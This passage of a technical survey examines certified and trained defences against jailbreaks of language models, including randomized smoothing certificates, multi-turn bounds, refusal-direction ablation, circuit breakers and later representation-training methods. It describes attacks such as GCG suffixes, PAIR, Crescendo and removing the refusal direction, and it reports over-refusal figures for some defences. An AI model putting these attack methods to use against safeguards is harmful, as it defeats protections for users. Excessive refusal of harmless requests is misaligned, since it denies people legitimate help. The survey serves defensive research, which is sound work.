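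More noise would cover larger swaps, but only by making the tokens hard to tell apart. With $\sigma=2$, even an optimal classifier would correctly identify which of two unrelated tokens produced a noisy embedding only 64% of the time. The finer measure therefore helps mainly with alternative spellings and close synonyms, and less with a suffix, whose tokens the attacker chooses freely.

Since token distance requires prompts of equal length, DCRS pads the prompt with dummy tokens to reserve room for a suffix. For example, a 15-token request with 20 dummies has 35 positions, and a 20-token suffix overwrites the dummies without making the prompt longer. The guarantee holds only at that fixed length, so a system has to reject longer prompts or leave them uncertified. A word inserted at the front still counts as a change at nearly every position.

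Even with padding, a majority vote based only on token counts has the same limit with long suffixes as edit distance. For the guarantee to hold, more than half of the runs must miss the suffix. If the suffix is at least as long as the request, more than half must also miss the request and so contain only dummies. The vote could then end in refusal only if the model refused blank prompts, which would make it refuse every short harmless question too.

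### Certifying text and pictures together

In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) also combine discrete and Gaussian noise, but they add the Gaussian noise to an image and randomly replace tokens in the text. They certify LLaVAGuard, a harm detector that reads text and images, whereas DCRS is for models that generate text.

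Some captions and pictures are harmless separately but hateful together. Certifying each separately isn't enough for such pairs, because an attacker can stay within both certified radii and still change the joint decision. Delattre and colleagues compute the worst case for both changes at once. Let $p(z\,|\,x)$ be the probability that noise turns the text $x$ into $z$, let $\gamma(z)=p(z\,|\,x')/p(z\,|\,x)$ compare the attacked text $x'$ with the original, and let $r$ be the distance the picture moves. If the detector flags a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies of the original pair, they find the value of $t$ for which

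$$\sum_z p(z\,|\,x)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{2\sigma}+\frac{\sigma}{r}\log\frac{t}{\gamma(z)}\right)=p_A .$$

The smallest possible share of flagged copies after the attack is then

$$\sum_z p(z\,|\,x')\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{r}{2\sigma}+\frac{\sigma}{r}\log\frac{t}{\gamma(z)}\right).$$

If the text doesn't change, $\gamma(z)$ is always 1 and the result is the ordinary image certificate. With text alone, many noisy copies have the same $\gamma$, and the worst case may include some of them only fractionally. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) solves the text-only case as a knapsack problem. Adding Gaussian noise to the image breaks the ties, so one threshold $t$ is enough.

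The certificates rely on an extremely low threshold for flagging, because the system treats a pair as unsafe if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies look unsafe. Erase-and-check uses the same logic, in that one alarm is enough. If a detector flags only half of the noisy copies of a picture, the certified image radius is about $3.9\sigma$ at this threshold, compared with zero under a majority vote.

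For text, the noise has a 25% chance of replacing each appended token with a random one. It replaces all three tokens of a short suffix in 1.6% of copies, and all five of a longer one in 0.1%. Those copies contain no trace of the attack, so a detector that reliably flags noisy copies of the original will flag nearly all of them, which is enough to bring the share of flagged copies above 0.0046%. A majority vote could not certify even one appended token, since each survives in 75% of copies. With 10,000 copies at 99% confidence, sampling error limits the radius to five tokens even if the detector flags every copy.

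On average, the guarantees covered 3.07 appended tokens, or an image radius of 3.76 with one appended token. These averages are over the 100 of 400 examples on which at least one method certified something. When the attacker could replace any token in the text, the average fell to 0.33 tokens, because changing one or two words is often enough to make an unsafe pair safe. The noise needed for that guarantee also reduced the detector's accuracy on the unsafe pairs from 100% to about 32%. With noise only on the suffix, accuracy stayed around 95%.

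Adding noise only to the suffix requires knowing where the original text ends. That point is known when an application appends an untrusted document to its own instructions, but not when a chatbot receives a finished jailbreak.

Computing one certificate with 10,000 noisy copies took about 500 seconds on a data-centre graphics card. Clearing a harmless prompt takes more copies, because about 100,000 must pass without an alarm to show, at 99% confidence, that fewer than 0.0046% would raise one. The main evaluation set contains only unsafe pairs, so it doesn't measure how many harmless ones the system would flag.

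Delattre and colleagues also tried hiding random parts of the input, as Certified Semantic Smoothing does. With half of the text tokens and half of the image patches hidden, LLaVAGuard flagged only 12% of copies on average, although it flagged all 100 examples when nothing was hidden. They count none of the 100 as certifiable, which would be possible under a majority vote but not under their own threshold, because the 12% average is far above it. The drop still illustrates how easily a fragment can lose what made the whole input harmful, at least for a detector not specially trained on fragments.

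### Replacing words and rewriting prompts

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses the hypergeometric bound with the correct factor of 2. It makes copies of a text by replacing words at random positions with synonyms, and takes a vote. It also clusters the copies and keeps only the largest cluster, to remove those whose meaning seems to have drifted. With 1,000 copies per text at 95% confidence, GPT-3.5 had average radii of 1.58 words on short film reviews, 3.51 on news topics and 1.16 on school mathematics problems. The abstract mentions jailbreak defence, but the published experiments test only classification and mathematics.

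The synonyms undermine the proof because replacing a word with a synonym, unlike hiding it, doesn't remove its influence. If an attacker changes "cake" to "bomb", copies that replace the altered word might say "explosive", so the change can affect every copy. The published bound assumes that the change affects only copies that keep the altered word. It then multiplies this assumed effect by a factor between 0 and 1 for "semantic recovery stability", which makes the bound even more optimistic. A language model also shortens each text to its most important words before the vote. The radius counts changes to the shortened text, but one change to the full text could alter which words the model keeps.

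Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing works more like SmoothLLM. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, randomly damage characters or words in each copy, then have a language model repair the copy by paraphrasing, translating or correcting it. If a single copy leads to refusal with probability $\alpha$, the vote of $n$ copies ends in refusal with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ as long as

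$$\alpha\ge\frac12+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\epsilon)}{2n}} .$$

For ten copies and a 95% success rate, $\alpha$ must be at least 0.89. To guarantee this, Lin and colleagues assume that $\alpha$ grows at least in proportion to the amount of damage. They call the minimum growth rate a Lipschitz constant, although that term normally means a maximum rate. The assumption is a smoother form of $k$-instability, and an attacker can violate it with a prompt that still works after the damage.

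The test results are nevertheless better than SmoothLLM's. On Vicuna, the version trained to choose among repairs cut GCG's success rate from 95.2% to 0% and PAIR's from 98% to 20%. PAIR succeeded 22% of the time when it could adapt to the defence. Accuracy at following instructions fell from 38.1% to 36.7%, whereas SmoothLLM lowered it to 19.8%. Ten copies took 7.7 seconds, compared with 1.6 for two and 0.7 for one.

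### Conversations

All of these guarantees are for a single prompt, but many jailbreaks build up over several turns. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) models a conversation as a sequence of states, each an embedding of everything said so far. Let $p$ be the lowest probability, over all safe states and all messages the attacker may send, that the next state is also safe. A conversation of $k$ turns then stays safe with probability at least $p^k$. With $p=0.95$, the guarantee is 60% for 10 turns, 36% for 20 and 8% for 50.

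Liu and colleagues try to slow this decay with an assumption called safety persistence. A state's margin is its distance from the nearest unsafe state. They assume that from any safe state, whatever the attacker sends, the next state has a probability of at least $\beta$ of being safe and keeping at least a fixed fraction of the margin. The conversation then stays safe for $k$ turns with probability at least $\beta^k$, and therefore at least $1-k(1-\beta)$. With $\beta=0.98$, the second bound guarantees at least a 90% chance of staying safe for five turns.

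Under their definitions, $\beta$ is at most $p$, because staying safe and keeping the margin is at least as demanding as just staying safe. The new bound is therefore never better than the old one, though they present it as an improvement whenever $\beta$ is larger than $p$. Their Llama 2 estimates of 0.79 for $\beta$ and 0.78 for $p$ must reflect estimation error. They estimate $\beta$ from 100 random state-message pairs for each cluster of similar states, and random messages are unlikely to include the worst one.

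They also bound the probability of a safe turn separately for turns within a cluster and turns that move between clusters. In their example, 17 turns are safe with probability 0.98 each and three transitions with probability 0.7 each, so all 20 turns are safe with probability 24%, compared with 12% if $p=0.9$ for every turn. But if some turns are safe with probability only 0.7, then $p$ can't be 0.9. The improvement comes from assuming only three transitions, and the attacker may be able to force more.

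Liu and colleagues computed bounds for six models from 2023 and 2024, allowing the attacker to change up to five characters in each scripted message. They compared the bounds with a scripted version of Crescendo, an attack that starts with harmless questions and gradually escalates. The table gives the percentage of conversations that stay safe throughout.

| Model | Bound, 5 turns | Measured, 5 turns | Bound, 10 turns | Measured, 10 turns |
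|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55 | 78 | 32 | 62 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 74 | 28 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44 | 65 | 22 | 49 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40 | 62 | 18 | 45 |
| Llama 2 7B | 36 | 55 | 13 | 38 |
| Vicuna 7B | 28 | 46 | 8 | 30 |

The measured rates are all above the bounds, but this doesn't confirm the bounds, since a stronger attack could lower the rates. This version of Crescendo follows fixed templates, while the original adapts to the model's replies. Even valid bounds would cover only misspelled versions of particular scripts. Computing the bounds for one model took about 2.5 hours on a single graphics card.

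### Repeated tries

An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each try succeeds independently with probability $q$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is $1-(1-q)^n$. With $q=0.001$, the attacker has an even chance of success after 693 tries. Keeping the risk below 1% over 10,000 tries requires $q$ to be at most about one in a million. Proving that bound on $q$ by sampling, at 99.9% confidence, takes about 6.9 million runs without a failure.

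A valid certificate covers every variant in its set at once, so it doesn't weaken as the attacker tries more of them. However, it applies to the exact vote over all possible samples, and a deployed system takes only a limited number. Suppose a model refuses on every 10-token fragment of a 50-token request. Three altered tokens can lower the share of refusals to 50.4%, which is still a majority, so the certificate holds. But a vote of 1,000 sampled runs would then lack a majority for refusal about 41% of the time, and an attacker would need only two or three tries. With two altered tokens, the share stays above 63%, and the same vote would fail less than once in $10^{16}$ tries.

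The system can extend the guarantee to a third altered token by refusing whenever the vote is close. If it answers only when at least 60% of the 1,000 runs comply, an attack with three altered tokens succeeds less than once in a billion tries. Harmless prompts must also reach 60%, so the system will refuse some that it would have answered under a simple majority.

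## Circuit breakers and other training on internal representations

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a training method, called circuit breakers, that alters the internal representations accompanying harmful text so that the model can't continue such text coherently. Voting over many copies of a prompt leaves the model unchanged and needs extra runs for its guarantee, whereas a model trained with circuit breakers needs no extra runs. Tests show that the trained model resists many attacks, but there is no proof of its robustness.

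### The evidence for a refusal direction

Training of this kind relies on harmful and harmless text having recognisably different representations. The best-known evidence that refusal depends on a simple feature of them comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). For each chat model, the researchers estimated a refusal direction from the difference of means. They scaled it to a vector $r$ of length 1 and removed it from every internal representation $h$:

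$$h_{\text{new}}=h-(r\cdot h)\,r .$$

Removing the component of each activation $h$ along the refusal direction $r$ sets the refusal score $r\cdot h$ to zero at every layer and token position. After this change, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction instead made them refuse harmless instructions.

Someone who can only send text can't edit representations this way, but jailbreak prompts have a similar effect. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* reports that six kinds of jailbreak all reduced the similarity between the representations and the refusal direction, by up to 83%.

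*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises later work which found that families of directions can each control refusal, and that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. A jailbreak can therefore suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety and refusals of vague requests. The directions for these kinds differed, but steering a model along any of them gave much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

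*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) offers an explanation for why refusal depends on so few directions. Refusals often begin with the same word, such as "I". Training on that first word pushes the last layer's representation towards the word's output vector, so if every refusal begins the same way, every example pushes in a similar direction.

Labunets measures how spread out the directions are by the stable rank, the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest of them. For a matrix that records only the first token of each refusal, the stable rank is $1/f$, where $f$ is the share of refusals that begin with the most common first token. If 80% of refusals begin with "I", the stable rank is 1.25, and if refusals are split evenly among 16 first tokens, it is 16. In OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, the representations of harmful prompts had a stable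 rank of only about 1 to 3 after subtracting the average representation of harmless prompts.

To test the explanation, Labunets trained copies of the model to refuse 40 chemistry questions with 1 to 16 different openings, and compared the copies once each refused about 60% of the time. Copies trained with more openings had a higher stable rank, and removing the single refusal direction undid fewer of their refusals. The experiments cover one model with a billion parameters, and Labunets doubts that varied openings would be a complete defence.

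The position of a representation along a refusal-related direction also predicts whether a jailbreak works. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of activations, on Llama 2 13B's representation just before it began its answer. Given one successful and one failed jailbreak, the probe ranked them correctly about 97% of the time. Park, Kim and colleagues do not claim that this direction causes the outcome.

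### The rerouting loss

Zou and colleagues start with two copies of a model. One stays frozen as a reference, and the other trains through LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to its layers. For a text $x$, let $h_0(x)$ be the reference's representation and $h(x)$ the trained copy's. On harmful text, the training minimises

$$L_{\text{reroute}}=\max\big(0,\;\cos(h_0(x),h(x))\big).$$

The cosine is 1 when the representation points in its old direction and 0 when it is perpendicular to that direction. Taking the maximum of the cosine and zero removes any reward for turning the representation further. The old direction led to a harmful continuation, and the later layers can make little use of a perpendicular one, so the answer tends to become incoherent or turn into a refusal.

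On harmless text, the training minimises

$$L_{\text{retain}}=\|h_0(x)-h(x)\| ,$$

which holds the representation in place, in length as well as direction. At step $t$ of $T$, the total loss is

$$L=\alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big)L_{\text{reroute}}+\alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,L_{\text{retain}} .$$

Zou and colleagues used $\alpha=10$ for Llama 3 8B, so the weights on the two terms start at 10 and 0 and end at 5 and 5. For Mistral 7B they used $\alpha=5$. The loss acts on layers 10 and 20, with adapters in every layer up to 20. Training took 150 steps of 16 examples each, or about 20 minutes on one data-centre graphics card.

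Zou and colleagues used an uncensored language model to write the harmful requests and answers, then removed any that closely resembled the test requests. Llama normally refuses such requests, so it would seldom form the representations that accompany a harmful answer. The researchers therefore included harmful answers with the request deleted. The harmless set contained ordinary conversations and XSTest, a collection of harmless questions that sound harmful. For Llama, it also contained refusals, because the model lost some of its general ability without them.

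The method targets harmful answers rather than particular attacks. Many different jailbreaks can lead to the same instructions for making a weapon, so a model that can't produce those instructions should resist all of those jailbreaks. But in Zou and colleagues' own experiments, protection against one category of harm depended on how close the training examples were to that category.

### Attack success and capability

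The table gives attack success rates in percent on requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks.

| Attack | Mistral, before | Mistral, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| GCG suffix | 88.7 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| Writing the start of the answer | 95.0 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
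| Choosing embeddings freely | 92.1 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Editing the representations | 73.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

An attacker needs more access to write the start of the answer, choose embeddings or edit representations than to type a prompt. PAIR, a semantic attack, succeeded most often of the prompt-space attacks against both retrained models.

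The training reduced the models' abilities only slightly. On MT-Bench, which grades conversations out of 10, Mistral's score fell from 7.60 to 7.53 and Llama's from 8.05 to 8.00. The average over six tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed at 65.4 for Mistral and fell from 68.8 to 68.3 for Llama. On 500 harmless requests from real users, the refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama.

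Zou and colleagues also tried reading the representations without changing them. A probe checked each token of the answer, and if it flagged any of them, the system replaced the answer with a refusal. With the probe set to over-refuse about as often as rerouting, attacks on Mistral succeeded an average of 14.3% of the time across five tests, compared with 11.2% for rerouting. On Llama, the averages were 6.8% for the probe and 3.1% for rerouting. Nobody designed these attacks to fool the probe, so attacks that target it might succeed more often.

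### Successors

Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, use distances instead of angles to move the harmful representations. Let $v_s$ be the change that training makes to the representation of a safe text, and $v_u$ the change for an unsafe one. Their method, RepBend, minimises

$$\tfrac12\|v_s\|-\alpha\|v_u\|-\beta\,C+\gamma\,D .$$

The first term keeps the representations of safe text, including harmful requests followed by refusals, close to the originals. The second pushes the representations of unsafe text as far as possible from the originals. $C$ is the average cosine similarity among the representations of harmful requests, so the third term moves them towards one common direction, like that of a standard refusal. $D$ measures how far the model's token probabilities on harmless text have drifted from the original model's.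 The method worked best from layer 20 onwards.

Across eight attack tests, RepBend cut the average success rate from 60.6% to 3.2% on Mistral 7B and from 34.0% to 3.1% on Llama 3 8B. Circuit breakers trained in the same setup cut it to 19.2% and 8.6%. General ability fell by 1.5 points on Mistral and 1.2 on Llama.

Yousefpour and colleagues also found much more over-refusal with circuit breakers than the original tests had suggested. On harmless prompts worded to look suspicious, the original Llama complied 92.0% of the time and the RepBend version 89.2%, but the circuit-breaker Llama that Zou and colleagues released complied only 52.4% of the time. Its 6.2% refusal rate was measured on everyday requests, which seldom come close to the boundary.

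RepBend also has side effects. In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) tested the released Llama version on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It scored 49%, compared with 75% for the original model. They point out that the term $-\alpha\|v_u\|$ has no lower limit, so training keeps pushing harmful representations further away for as long as it runs.

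Their own loss, a triplet loss, compares two distances. For harmful text it is

$$\max\big(0,\;\text{dist}(h,c)-\text{dist}(h,h_0)+g\big),$$

where $c$ is the average of the new harmful representations. The loss reaches zero once $h$ is closer to $c$ than to its old position $h_0$ by at least $g$, so there is no reward for going further. A matching term keeps each harmless representation closer to its old position than to $c$. In a second version, Simko and colleagues also train a small attack module inside the network that changes representations to elicit harmful answers, and they use the results as harder training examples.

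The table compares the methods on Llama 3 8B, with all figures in percentages. The token attack is related to GCG but stronger. For the embedding attack, Simko and colleagues ran six settings on each request and kept the most harmful result.

| Model | Token attack succeeds | Embedding attack succeeds | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.0 | 90.2 | 75.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 3.8 | 29.3 | 75.4 |
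| RepBend | 6.3 | 39.0 | 49.1 |
| Triplet loss | 0.0 | 12.2 | 74.3 |
| Triplet loss with attack module | 2.5 | 4.9 | 74.9 |

These success rates come from a judge that grades the whole answer. A second judge gave much higher success rates for embedding attacks, between 66% and 90% for the four retrained models. Simko and colleagues attribute the difference to the second judge's tendency to grade an answer by its first few words, even when the rest is incoherent.

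*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* addresses the weakness of relying on a single refusal direction. Each round of training finds a direction whose removal disables refusal, then removes it and all the earlier ones from the representations while teaching the model to refuse anyway. The model therefore has to develop a new way of refusing each time. On harmless prompts, training removes nothing and teaches the model to stay close to its original token probabilities.

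After ten rounds, the average success rate of six jailbreaks on five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters had fallen from 28.4% to 1.6%. The best rival method reached 2.1%, but the difference between the two is not statistically significant. One attack that reverses word order still succeeded 21.5% of the time on Gemma 2 9B. The main over-refusal result is 88.5% compliance with harmless prompts, averaged over ordinary instructions and XSTest questions. On XSTest alone, the average refusal rate rose from 7.6% to 20.4%.

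The redundancy appears real. With all ten directions removed, the retrained Llama 3 8B complied with only 1% of harmful requests, while a version trained by removing one direction at a time complied with 97%. However, only the first five directions were noticeably active on harmful prompts. The refusals that remain after all ten are removed must come from something else, perhaps a nonlinear feature, which a score along any of these directions would not detect.

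### Where these methods stand

Most of the measured protection disappeared in some settings when other researchers later ran stronger tests. In their 2026 survey, Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks against circuit breakers on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The defence stopped between 23% and 100% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, depending on the attack and the model, averaging about 71% on Mistral and 77% on Llama. Zou and colleagues had reported 87% and 90%. The survey also confirmed that the method has low overhead. It uses no extra tokens, adds about 0.2 seconds of delay and slightly lowers accuracy in mathematics and logic.

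Hidden State Guard, a defence that only reads the representations, did better in the same survey. It uses a classifier to block suspicious prompts before the main model answers. It prevented at least 96% of the successes for 11 of the 13 attacks, but only 32% to 46% for an attack spread over several turns and 20% to 49% for one that translates the request. Xu and colleagues consider such defences promising and call for tests against attackers who adapt to them.

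### Why a low loss is not a certificate

All of these methods compute their losses on sampled texts. Two models with the same representations and token probabilities on every training text have the same loss, even if one complies with a request that differs from a training example by one word. A low loss proves nothing about that request unless something limits how far the representation can move when the word changes.

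Training has a weaker effect on inputs that differ from the training examples. Simko and colleagues altered 159 harmful requests and their answers by randomly capitalising letters or translating them into five languages. They compared how far training had moved the representations of the altered and original versions. For the altered version whose movement was smallest relative to the original's, the representation moved on average 63% as far as the original's with circuit breakers, 70% with RepBend and 80% with the triplet loss. Simko and colleagues state that their method is not guaranteed to withstand every attack.

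Context can matter even more. Park and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, describing a conscientious personality. The success rate of the same attack prompts rose from 2% to 58%. This illustrates that a low success rate in one context is little guarantee of a low rate in another, though it doesn't measure how circuit breakers would fare, because Llama 2 has only ordinary safety training.

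### Wider gaps need steeper slopes

Suppose the embeddings of two texts are a distance $d$ apart and their representations at some layer are a distance $G$ apart. Any Lipschitz bound $K$ for the layers in between must satisfy $G\le Kd$, so

$$K\ge\frac{G}{d}.$$

If a harmful text and a harmless one start with similar representations, rerouting must move them further apart. Suppose both representations have length 10 and their cosine similarity is 0.9, which puts them $\sqrt{20}\approx4.5$ apart. Perfect training leaves the harmless representation unchanged and the harmful one with no positive component along its old direction. The harmless one has a component of $10\times0.9=9$ along that direction, so the two are now at least 9 apart. If the texts differ by one word and their embeddings are 1.4 apart, $K$ must now be at least 6.4, up from 3.2.

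The real gap can be much wider because the rerouting loss controls only the direction of a harmful representation. Zou and colleagues report that its length often increases dramatically. Yousefpour and colleagues compared 1,000 harmful prompts with 1,000 harmless ones and found that RepBend moved the representations of the two groups further apart, especially in the later layers.

A wider gap can still help because it leaves room for a larger margin, and the certified radius is the margin divided by $K$. Suppose a request has a margin of 1 and $K$ is 20, so the radius is 0.05. If training raises the margin to 10 and $K$ to 40, the radius grows to 0.25. If $K$ rises to 400 instead, the radius falls to 0.025, even though the refusal score at the request is much further from the threshold.

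Which of these happens depends on how the representation changes between the two texts. It can change gradually over the whole distance, with a slope of $G/d$, or abruptly, very close to the harmful text. The loss is the same in both cases because it depends only on the endpoints. Few of the points in between correspond to real prompts, but a Lipschitz bound has to cover them too. The published results don't include $K$, so they don't show whether training raised or lowered the certified radius.

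### What a guarantee would need

The first requirement is a bound on how far the representation can move when the prompt changes. Llama 3 and Mistral use standard attention and residual connections, which make this bound infinite or enormous. The residual connections alone would multiply it by about a million by layer 10 and a trillion by layer 20. Early layers are therefore much easier to bound, but RepBend worked best in the later ones.

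Applying this training to a Lipschitz-bounded transformer would give a small Lipschitz bound but greatly reduce accuracy. Randomized smoothing of the refusal score would work without a small bound, though it would require running the model many times per prompt.

A certificate also needs a margin for each harmful request, measured against a fixed threshold. The published figures are mostly averages, which don't give the margin of any particular request. In the retrained Llama of *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, the five active directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.07 to 0.08 with the representations of harmful prompts, and at most 0.03 with those of harmless ones. Two of the jailbreaks lowered the average similarity for the first two directions by 53% to 58%, almost to the harmless level, and for the other three by 25% to 45%.

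Several independent directions could enlarge the radius. Suppose a system refuses whenever at least one of $n$ scores is above its threshold, the directions are at right angles to each other, and the margins are $m_1,\dots,m_n$. To push every score below its threshold, an attacker has to move the representation by at least

$$\sqrt{m_1^2+\dots+m_n^2}.$$

With five equal margins, the certified radius is $\sqrt5\approx2.2$ times as large as with one, but only if each direction is enough for refusal by itself. In the retrained Llama, only three of the ten directions made the model refuse more than 90% of harmless instructions when added alone, so the gain there might be closer to $\sqrt3\approx1.7$.

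Finally, the score has to determine the answer, and no theorem shows that a rerouted representation always leads to harmless text. The system could guarantee this link with a fixed rule: compute the score at the end of the prompt and, whenever it is above the threshold, return a standard refusal instead of letting the model answer.

Under this rule, the guarantee applies to a harm detector that reads the model's own representations. The rule gives up the main attraction of circuit breakers, their ability to interrupt an answer that turns harmful only after it has begun. Certifying a probe on the answer would be harder, because a change to the prompt can also change the answer that the probe reads.

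None of the works discussed here supplies all three parts. Zou and colleagues' probe has a fixed rule for refusing, but no bound on the representations it reads. The Lipschitz-bounded transformers have a bound but were not trained to refuse. The certified feature similarity for images limits how far the features can move, but not what the model then writes.
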